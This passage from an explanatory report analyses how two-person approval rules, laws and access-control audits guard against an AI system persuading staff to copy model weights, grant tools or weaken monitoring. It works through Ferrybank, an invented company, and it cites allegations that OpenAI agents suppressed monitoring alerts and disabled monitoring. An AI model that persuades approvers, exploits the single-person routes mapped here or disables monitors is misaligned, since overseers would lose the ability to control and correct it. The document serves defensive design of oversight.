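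Even when two people both check, they can miss the same error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* records 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of them the nurses had discussed the incorrect step.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Two people who each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests will both approve only 1% of them if their failures are independent, and more if they share a weakness. The same was true of the two AI reviewers discussed earlier. Engineers often allow for shared weaknesses by separating failures whose causes affect every person or component at once from failures whose causes affect only one.

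Let p be the chance that one approver fails, and b the share of those failures that have a common cause. Both approvers fail through the common cause with probability b × p. Each fails for individual reasons with probability (1 − b) × p, so the chance that both do so is the square of that. The chance that both approvers fail is therefore approximately:

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With p = 0.1 and b = 0.3, this gives 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049, or about 3.5%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for approvals at AI companies. The table keeps p at 0.1 and varies the common share, b.

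| Share of failures with a common cause | Two approvers both fail | Three approvers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

With a common share of 30%, adding a third approver lowers the risk only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Keeping two approvers and halving the common share to 15% lowers it to 2.2%. An organisation that chooses a quorum without checking what the approvers have in common may therefore pay for an extra person who reduces the risk very little. The last row describes Bybit's signers, because the altered website misled all of them.

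Once an operator has been persuaded, the more relevant number is the chance that the second person also fails. If failures are independent, that is still 10%. With a common share of 30%, it is 3.5% divided by 10%, or 35%, so the rule removes about 65% of the risk instead of the 90% assumed in the earlier calculation about model weights. With the same invented costs, a second approval would pay for itself if the yearly chance of losing the weights exceeded about 1 in 3,250, up from 1 in 4,500. A loss that large therefore still justifies the rule at very low probabilities.

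### When one AI system informs both approvers

An AI system that talks to both the engineer and her colleague, or writes the summary they both read, can make both approvals fail for the same reason. It may give him its argument weeks before she makes her request, so he thinks he formed his opinion independently. If its summary describes a transfer as a routine backup and omits that the server belongs to somebody else, two conscientious people can approve the transfer, much as Bybit's signers did. Two different AI reviewers would have the same problem if they worked from that summary.

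A summary also primes the approver, even if every sentence in it is true. An approver who reads the summary first begins with a conclusion and looks for reasons to reject it, whereas one who starts from the command has to work out what it does. The engineer can have the same effect by explaining her reasons before her colleague looks at the request.

The 10% figure came from treating failures as accidents, but a system seeking approval can raise both p, the rate at which each approver fails, and b, the share of those failures with a common cause. It can suggest making the request on a busy evening, or describe it in words that reassured the approver last time. If p rose to 30% and b to 70%, both approvers would fail about 22% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.3)² is roughly 0.218.

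The hospital results do not apply directly to a persuaded engineer. She wants the approval, whereas nurses want to catch the error, so a second check may work less well in her case. But nurses check familiar doses all day, and a request to send model weights to a new server is unusual enough to get a bored approver's attention. Requests to grant an AI system tools are more routine, as the dose checks are.

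### Making the second judgement independent

The first remedy is to show the approver the exact command, the files it touches and the destination, taken directly from the system that will carry it out. He can still read a summary afterwards. If this adds ten minutes to each review, a company that handles 30 tool grants a week will need another five hours a week. An approver who cannot read a configuration file will gain nothing from seeing one, so the company may have to train approvers or simplify the commands until people can understand them.

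Raw evidence would not have helped Bybit's signers if they had looked it up on the same website. At least one approver therefore needs a separate channel, such as a different program on a different device, that decodes the request independently. An attacker would then have to alter both displays in the same way. The company has to buy or build the second program, keep it up to date and stop the same administrator from running both. Harmless bugs will sometimes make the two displays disagree, but staff must still stop at every mismatch, because the second channel gives no protection if they learn to click past its warnings.

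Some approvers should also be people who do not work with the AI system, because they have had no long conversations with it and have no reason to feel grateful for its help. They also know less about it, however, so they may refuse sensible requests or approve things they don't understand. They lose the use of a helpful assistant, and a small company may not have enough suitable people. Covering one such post day and night would take about five people working 35 hours a week, not counting holidays. But one person can always restrict the system in an emergency, and most requests to loosen a restriction can wait until morning, so cover during office hours may be enough.

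The last remedy is to have the approver record a judgement before any discussion. The approval software could first show him only the raw request and have him record what he thinks it does and whether he would allow it, before it shows him the engineer's reasons and lets the two of them talk. A nurse does the same when she calculates a dose before hearing her colleague's figure. Each approval will take longer, and approvers will initially refuse more requests, because some ordinary ones look alarming without an explanation. The approver must be free to change his mind, since the engineer may know something important. But an auditor should review a change from no to yes after a conversation, because successful persuasion would produce the same record.

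Hospitals have ordered independent checks without providing the means to do them. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring these checks only in higher-risk situations and supporting them with enough staff and workable technology. An AI company following this advice would apply all four remedies to copying weights and changing oversight, and perhaps only the first to routine grants of tool access.

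A company can also estimate how independent its approvers are by planting harmless test requests that they ought to refuse. Suppose two approvers each see the same 100 requests and each wrongly approves 10, including the same 4. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about one. By the formula above, the common share is roughly 36%, but four shared mistakes give only a rough estimate, and the true joint rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The tests use up staff time and some goodwill. The company would also learn little about persuasion from them unless the AI system, or someone imitating it, had argued for the requests beforehand.

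### Sagan's warning about extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can even make an organisation less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) responds to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gives three reasons why adding guards could backfire.

One problem is what Sagan calls common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas by simulation, and an earlier version of that paper retells his example of an aircraft. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each extra guard is one more person who might be working for terrorists.

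Another is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet some switches were apparently upside down. The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An engineer might write careless requests because she trusts the approver to catch any problem.

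The political scientist Matthew Bunn replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect one another, and added that hurried hiring can weaken background checks. But he argued that this only shows the need to think carefully about numbers, as Sagan acknowledged. Larger teams can also help, because a site with very few guards cannot spare two people for every critical task and may need to hire more before it can have a two-person rule.

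Bunn also showed that Sagan's figures on shirking depend heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards are 84% effective together, four are hardly better than one, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. No public data showed which model was more accurate, so he proposed measuring the effect of adding guards in mock attacks.

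The same reasoning shows how much less careful two approvers must become when they share the job before they are worse than one. If one approver working alone fails 10% of the time and the two fail independently, each would have to fail more than about 32% of the time, because 0.32² is roughly 0.1. If 30% of each approver's failures are common to both, the limit falls to about 24%. In either case, shirking would have to more than double each person's failure rate. That seems unlikely for a rare request to copy weights, but it is quite possible for the fiftieth tool grant of the week.

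In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, common-mode error made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not have this effect. Because he built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how strong these effects are at a real site.

Sagan's aircraft example also fits guards better than approvers. A treacherous guard may be able to let attackers in without help, but a persuaded approver whose signature is one of two cannot do anything until somebody else signs. Requiring more signatures does not give any signer more power. Sagan's warning applies more directly if the company enlarges the pool of people who may sign, or gives each new approver an administrator's account.

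Some engineers, including Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), would rather eliminate dangerous conditions, simplify the system or make a harmful action physically difficult than add checks. Their paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, ranks redundancy among the least effective and most expensive approaches to safety. It cites a reactor in Michigan where, in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

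For an AI company, this could mean giving the machines that hold the weights no command for sending files to outside addresses. If two people were misled into approving such a transfer, the software could not carry it out. They could still approve a software change that added the command, so such a change would need the most independent approvers the company has.

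## What laws, standards and voluntary accords require

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few AI laws that specify how many people must agree before anyone acts. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

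Under the Act, if a stadium's camera system flags a man at the gate as someone the stadium has banned, two members of staff must each check the match before anyone turns him away. One of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says this is meant to avoid the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

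The second confirmation is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the rule where it matters most.

The rule offers little protection against an administrator who has been persuaded. If an AI assistant convinced the stadium system's administrator that a banned man deserved to get in, the administrator could delete the man's photograph from the list. The cameras would then never flag him, so nobody would have a match to confirm. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, but it does not specify who may restart a system after it has been stopped.

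European Union amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the application of Article 14(5) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private stadium that installs its cameras in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may never need the second confirmation.

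The same amendments gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. Its officials may enter the premises, copy records and question staff, and they can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses which employees one of its outside assessors may interview. An inspector who could question any administrator could probably find out who can switch off a monitor without anyone else's help, but could enforce only the duties in the Act.

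### The EU Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity and to reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not defer these duties.

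Under the Code, each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and adopt measures that meet that goal. An appendix lists measures under headings that include protecting unreleased weights, hardening the interfaces that reach them, and insider threats (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). A signatory may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

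This goes further than Anthropic's 2025 standard, which excluded insiders with access to the weights. However, the measure does not specify which insiders the goal must cover. A company that guarded its weights only against staff with no access to them could still claim to have considered insider threats. The security commitment also covers only unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it does not apply to an engineer who gives a model a new network route.

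The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from a model weaker than a free one, so the exemption makes sense for theft. It is less suited to persuasion, because an exempt model could still talk an administrator into giving it access to the company's other systems.

The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers a model that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chief executive who can overrule the safety team probably belongs to the second group. A night-shift administrator fits less obviously, although she may be able to do more harm with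 one command than the chief executive could. A model that persuades her might instead fall under loss of control.

Signatories must write scenarios for each risk. They may include one in which a model persuades an administrator, but that measure does not require it. Two other provisions would help a company that had considered this scenario. When a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for safeguards that may be circumvented, deactivated or subverted. It must also explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed with a model, which could reveal whether one executive made the decision alone.

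### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets round oversight.

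SB 53 therefore explicitly mentions insiders but lets each company decide how to guard against them. Whether a copy of the weights is "unauthorised" depends largely on the company's own rules. If the rules let an engineer move weights on her own judgment, her copy might count as authorised until somebody examined her reasons. If they require a second approval and a named destination, a copy made without them is plainly unauthorised. A company that promises two-party control in its framework and then lets staff skip it also risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

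The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that lied to an engineer until she switched off the monitoring might well qualify. If she switched it off because the model persuaded her without saying anything false, or because she was attached to the model, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

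SB 53's strongest whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, they may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what has happened.

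A safety researcher who thought a model had won over her manager could use this channel, but an administrator who noticed the same thing might not be protected, even though he was better placed to see it. The provisions cover only dangers to the public, so somebody who believes the company is mistreating a model has no claim under them. They also do not protect an engineer who sends the weights to a stranger, whatever her motives.

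New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar safety plans from large developers and faster incident reports, within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which could matter more for access rules than either deadline. The NSA's auditors found unlocked racks by trying the doors. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety plan would catch breaches of the plan, but would have no reason to object if it never mentioned who can disable the monitoring.

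### NIST's controls

Congress has imposed a two-person rule before, on the NSA's administrators after Snowden. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, already contains the technical language for such rules. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their information systems, and private companies can choose to.

Three of its controls correspond closely to the invariants. AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and to set access permissions accordingly. NIST's explanation adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, a separation that Alexander said the NSA's own networks lacked. AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two-party control over chosen commands or actions. AU-9 protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion, and one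 optional addition requires two people to approve deleting or moving records.

These controls leave some details for each organisation to decide. AC-3(2), for instance, does not specify which commands need two people's approval. A company could apply it only to payments, truthfully say that it uses dual authorisation, and still let one engineer copy a model alone. An outsider should therefore ask which commands the company chose.

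NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. AC-5, on separation of duties, is in the moderate and high baselines, but dual authorisation is in none of them, so even an agency with a high-impact system has to choose to add it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. That warning about delay is consistent with letting one person stop a model alone.

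In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI, including ones for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay could fill in some of the catalogue's blanks, for example by naming the transfer of model weights as an action that needs two people. Private companies would have to comply only if a law or contract required it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject.

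The accord is a voluntary statement, so nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing. Even a company that kept every promise would have wide discretion, since "internal controls" could mean two-party control over weights or an annual training course. The board committee could stop a persuaded executive from loosening oversight if its approval were required, but not if it only received reports.

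The table compares these texts with the five invariants, which protect (1) oversight, (2) weights, (3) tool grants, (4) the rules themselves and (5) the record of every attempt.

| Text | Force and start date | Invariants covered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding from 2 December 2027 | None | Two people confirm a biometric match |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published 10 July 2025 | 1 and 2, in part | Security goal must include insiders; risk margin must allow for disabled safeguards |
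| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | 1, 2 and 5, in part | Published framework, incident reports and whistleblower channel |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State law, passed by autumn 2026 | 5, in part | Independent audits |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | 5, in part | Safety plans and incident reports |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on federal agencies, optional for companies; current revision from 2020 | All five, if the organisation selects the right controls | Dual authorisation, separation of duties and protected records |
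| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | 5, in part | Outside auditor and board committee |

Granting an AI system access to tools and changing the approval system itself get the least attention. Legislators have written mostly about stolen model weights and dangerous models, and a routine change to a permissions file does not resemble either.

### California's suit against OpenAI

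A court can sometimes order measures that no statute specifies. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He had served the company with a subpoena at the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity.

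According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The suit also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

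One allegation bears directly on the first invariant. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used permissions borrowed from the employees they worked for, any of those employees could probably have done the same, with or without an AI system's encouragement. If the agents gained access another way, the fault was in the software, and a rule about approvals might not have helped.

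OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. It also denied obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The state points to an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

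Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and fined both of the named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total, and the state also wants any profits that came from the alleged misconduct. But an order to change how the company works would probably matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to compel OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order that only required monitoring would not specify who can turn it off. A judge could address this by requiring two people from different departments to approve any reduction in monitoring.

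Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees a second possible benefit in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Emails and permission records might show who could have tightened the monitoring before July, and who decided not to. A settlement before trial could keep much of this private.

Bonta also argues in the suit that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, a company that publicly claims to follow the White House accord but ignores it might face a similar claim, although nobody could sue to enforce the accord itself.

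### The draft federal bill

A federal law could override many of the state rules. Anthropic privately circulated a draft of such a law in 2026, and the draft leaked. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has criticised it in detail, and the description here follows his account.

The leaked draft would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin concludes that it would undo most of the flagship laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also lists a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, apparently as another power to remove. But this clause is not connected to the part that overrides state law, so as written, the draft would let states keep that power.

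The federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the regulator, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

Inside a company, it makes sense to let one person stop a model and require several to restart it. The draft would do roughly the opposite for governments. Stopping a model would take both the Secretary and a judge, so the Secretary could let it run simply by refusing. The order would also expire automatically, so nobody would have to approve the restart. A Secretary who had come to trust a company's model, or its executives, could block a federal order to stop the model without breaking any rule.

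One reason not to copy the company's rule exactly is that a government could use a long stoppage to punish a company it disliked. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has grounds to fear this, given the hostility of some officials in the Trump administration. Requiring a court's approval is a reasonable protection, but more than one official could be allowed to ask for it. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge's check and remove the Secretary's veto.

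After the criticism, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. At the time of Wiblin's account, it was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, but not order a halt themselves.

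## A worked example: testing one organisation's permissions

The laws and standards leave each company to find out whether one person could do serious harm alone. In a small company, somebody can check this by hand in an afternoon. Ferrybank, an invented example, has 40 staff and runs one large model on rented servers. Most of the staff use the model as an assistant. Seven employees have permissions relevant to the check, and so does someone who works for the company that owns the servers.

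Ferrybank has a two-person rule. To change the monitoring, copy the weights to a new place or grant the model a tool, one person must request the action and another must approve it. In the table, R means that a person may request an action, and A means that they may approve it.

| Role | Monitoring | Weights | Tools | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | – | R | R | None |
| Platform engineer | R | R | R | Can open emergency access, which skips approvals |
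| Security analyst | R | A | – | Can reset the account administrator's login |
| Safety lead | A | – | A | None |
| Account administrator | – | – | – | Creates accounts and sets what each may do |
| Approval-software developer | – | – | – | Edits the rules on who must approve what |
| Chief executive | A | A | A | Can order any employee to make a request |
| Cloud administrator (outsider) | – | – | – | Controls the machines, disks and network that Ferrybank rents |

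### The calculation on paper

If we set aside the last column for now, each harm requires one R and one A from the same column. Nobody has both, so the smallest group that can cause each harm is two people. Four pairs could copy the weights, each made up of either the research engineer or the platform engineer and either the security analyst or the chief executive.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define this kind of check mathematically in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. Their policy names the permissions that a sensitive task needs and a number k, and an organisation satisfies it if no group of fewer than k people holds all of those permissions between them. In one of their examples, buying goods takes four permissions and the policy requires three people. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, and Bob works in accounting and quality control. Together they hold all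 four permissions, so the organisation breaks its policy, although neither of them looks especially powerful.

For a rule against any one person acting alone, k is 2, and the checker only has to check each person's permissions once. A company with 1,000 employees needs 1,000 checks, whereas checking every group of five would take about 8 trillion. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in a newer model of access control. They also found an algorithm that is much faster than trying every combination, although some realistic examples slowed it almost to its worst case. This difficulty doesn't affect the five invariants, because they concern one person at a time.

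Many organisations take a shortcut and make certain roles mutually exclusive, so nobody may hold both. Checking that staff obey such rules is easy, but Li and colleagues showed that checking whether the rules achieve their purpose can be very hard. For instance, if one role already includes every permission for a task, barring its holder from other roles doesn't stop that person from doing the whole task alone. A weaker version only forbids using both roles in one session, so a person can get round it by logging out and back in.

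People can also break a separation of duties by changing jobs. In another of the paper's examples, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to pay, and pays for his own order. At Ferrybank, a research engineer might request a copy of the weights on Friday, join the security team on Monday and approve the request himself. The approval software should therefore cancel people's open requests when they change roles.

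### Powers that lead to other powers

Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never gives a person another. The last column of Ferrybank's table breaks this assumption, so the checker has to work out what each person could gain before counting anything:

1. List everything the person can do now.
2. Add whatever those powers would let them obtain, such as a new account, a colleague's login or a changed rule.
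3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until it adds nothing.
4. See whether the final list is enough for the harm.

The process ends because the list only grows and the number of permissions is finite. To check two people together, the checker starts from their combined list, since they might be able to get something together that neither could get alone.

At Ferrybank, the account administrator can create a second identity for herself, make a request from one account and approve it from the other. The developer can edit the rules to let himself make requests without anyone's approval. The platform engineer can declare an emergency. The chief executive can tell an engineer to submit a request and then approve it himself. His order counts as a power here because an engineer will probably follow an ordinary-looking instruction from the head of the company.

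The cloud administrator appears nowhere in Ferrybank's approval system, but he can copy the disks that hold the weights, switch off the machine that runs the monitor, or open a network route for the model. The security analyst's route takes two passes. She gains the account administrator's login by resetting it on the first pass, and uses it to create whatever identities she needs on the second. A third pass adds nothing to anyone's list.

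Six of the eight people can therefore each cause all three harms alone. The smallest sufficient group is one person, even though everyone may have been following the two-person rule exactly as Ferrybank wrote it.

### Five repairs

Ferrybank closes these routes one at a time and recalculates after each repair.

| Repair | Who can still act alone |
|---|---|
| None yet | Account administrator, security analyst, developer, platform engineer, chief executive, cloud administrator |
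| The safety lead must approve new accounts, new permissions and login resets | Developer, platform engineer, chief executive, cloud administrator |
| The safety lead must approve changes to the approval rules | Platform engineer, chief executive, cloud administrator |
| Emergency access no longer covers monitoring, weights or tools | Chief executive, cloud administrator |
| The chief executive approves nothing | Cloud administrator |
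| The server owner's staff cannot get into Ferrybank's machines | Nobody |

The first repair closes two routes, because the analyst's route depended on the administrator's. But the minimum number of people an AI system would have to persuade stays at one until the last repair, when it rises to two. A board that tracked only this number would see no progress for months, so it should also ask for the names of the people who still have a route.

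The chief executive keeps the power to pause the model, and he can still order the safety lead to approve something. No software can prevent that, so he should need the board's consent to dismiss her.

The last repair depends on another company. Ferrybank can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. It can make the model stop whenever the monitor goes silent, and make the model's server refuse connections that are not on an approved list. These measures work only if staff at the company that owns the machines cannot enter a running machine, as Amazon claims for its Nitro system. If Ferrybank cannot verify this, it should record the smallest sufficient group as one and tell its board.

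After the repairs, nine of the 28 possible pairs can still cause at least one of the harms. The safety lead belongs to six of these pairs, one with each of the other employees. The repairs have made her the most useful person for an AI system to persuade. They have also made her hard to replace, because nobody can approve a tool grant, a change to the monitoring or a new login if she is ill.

### When approvers are away

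*Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, by Li, Tripunitara and Wang, studies how to keep a task possible when people are absent. Under the kind of policy it describes, the remaining staff must still have enough permissions between them to do the task after any s people are lost. The policy can also require several separate teams and limit the size of each. In the paper's example, five people in a finance office share the three permissions needed to release money. The office can still release money if any two of them are away, but not if all three people who can endorse a payment are away.

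The general problem is again hard to compute. But if the organisation needs only one team, of any size, it can count the people who hold the scarcest permission. That number must exceed s, the number of absences the organisation wants to tolerate. At Ferrybank only one person can approve tool grants, so the company cannot tolerate even one absence.

This aim conflicts with separation of duties. If everybody held every permission, no absence would matter, but anyone could act alone. The researchers therefore propose a combined policy that sets both the minimum number of people required for the task and the number of absences the organisation must be able to withstand.

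Ferrybank decides to train several approvers who make no requests themselves, and to require two of them to approve each request. Suppose each approver is available 90% of the time, there is a 5% chance that the model has already persuaded any given one, and these chances are independent. With three approvers, all three are available 72.9% of the time and exactly two are available 24.3% of the time, so a request can go ahead 97.2% of the time. The same method gives the other figures, and all the inputs are invented.

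| Quorum | Chance that enough approvers are available | Chance that enough are persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 81% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Three of seven | 99.98% | 0.38% |

Adding approvers without raising the quorum makes the company less likely to get stuck, but gives a persuaded requester more people to try. Requiring two of five approvers instead of two of two raises her chance of finding two willing approvers about ninefold. Three of five is better than two of three on both counts, although each request takes up a third person's time and the company has two more people to train. Common-cause failures would make the true figures in the last column higher.

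If copying the weights requires two approvals, the direct route involves persuading the requester and both approvers. The smallest sufficient group rises to three only if every indirect route also requires persuading at least three people. If the account administrator can still create new approvers with one colleague's consent, the smallest group remains two.

### Who chooses the approver

The last column of the table assumes that the requester can take her request to any approver she likes. If the software instead picks two of the five at random from those available, both will be persuaded only 0.25% of the time, the same as with two of two. Ferrybank would keep nearly all the availability of a large pool without the extra risk. Letting requesters choose is a problem even when they are honest, because they will tend to ask whoever approves fastest.

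She must not be able to draw new approvers after a refusal. Suppose the model has persuaded two of the five approvers. They are one of ten possible pairs, so each draw has a 10% chance of picking both. If she can get 20 draws by withdrawing and resubmitting her request, the chance of drawing that pair at least once is about 88%. A refused request should therefore go back to the same people, with the refusal attached.

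She could also choose her approvers by submitting the request on a night when only the persuaded pair is on duty. To prevent this, the software could hold ordinary requests until at least four of the five approvers are available, which is the case 92% of the time. The software would then draw the persuaded pair at most one time in six.

### The internet's root key

One of the best-documented quorums protects a key that much of the internet relies on. The domain name system turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures all depend on a single root key, which computers use to verify the answers, according to ICANN (2026), the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system. Four times a year, people meet at one of two secure sites in the United States and use the root key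 to sign the working keys for the next three months.

The devices that hold the root key work only when three of seven outside officers take part. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), no officer may be affiliated with ICANN, which manages the key through IANA, or with Verisign, which prepares the working keys. Each officer has the physical key to a deposit box that contains a smart card. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it, so the protection comes from the officers' physical keys and their presence.

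ICANN's own staff must also divide their duties. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), one person opens the safe that holds the devices, another opens the safe that holds the deposit boxes, and nobody may do both jobs. The person who runs the ceremony may enter the inner rooms only with a trained witness. A routine signing takes at least nine people. Before it, staff use a separate channel, such as a phone call, to confirm the digital fingerprint of the file they are about to sign. Bybit's signers lacked this check. Auditors also attend, and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) gives open witnessing as one of the two main reasons for holding ceremonies.

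Ferrybank's calculation also reveals an indirect route here. The deposit boxes stay in ICANN's safe, and the procedure lets staff force a box open if its key is unavailable. Under the published access rules, four employees (the person who runs the ceremony, a witness, and one person for each safe) could apparently reach everything they needed without any outside officer. They would have to break open three boxes, then explain the damage and any alarms. The outside officers therefore seem to make secret misuse much harder without making misuse impossible.

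Requiring a quorum can disrupt a ceremony if too few officers are available. In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, the lock on one of the safes failed while staff were replacing it. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account by one of the outside officers, a locksmith expected to drill the safe open in a few hours but took two days. Three officers were able to stay on, exactly the number required. If one of them had flown home, ICANN would have had to reconvene later or change its next ceremony in Virginia.

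The ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February, three days late. The key was never at risk and the service continued without interruption, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The organisers had left enough time before the old signatures expired to absorb the delay. Ferrybank could accept a similar delay for copying weights, which it rarely does and can plan in advance, but not for restoring a service that customers are using.

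The ceremonies continue, and operators switched to a new root key on schedule in October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems.

### Designing emergency access

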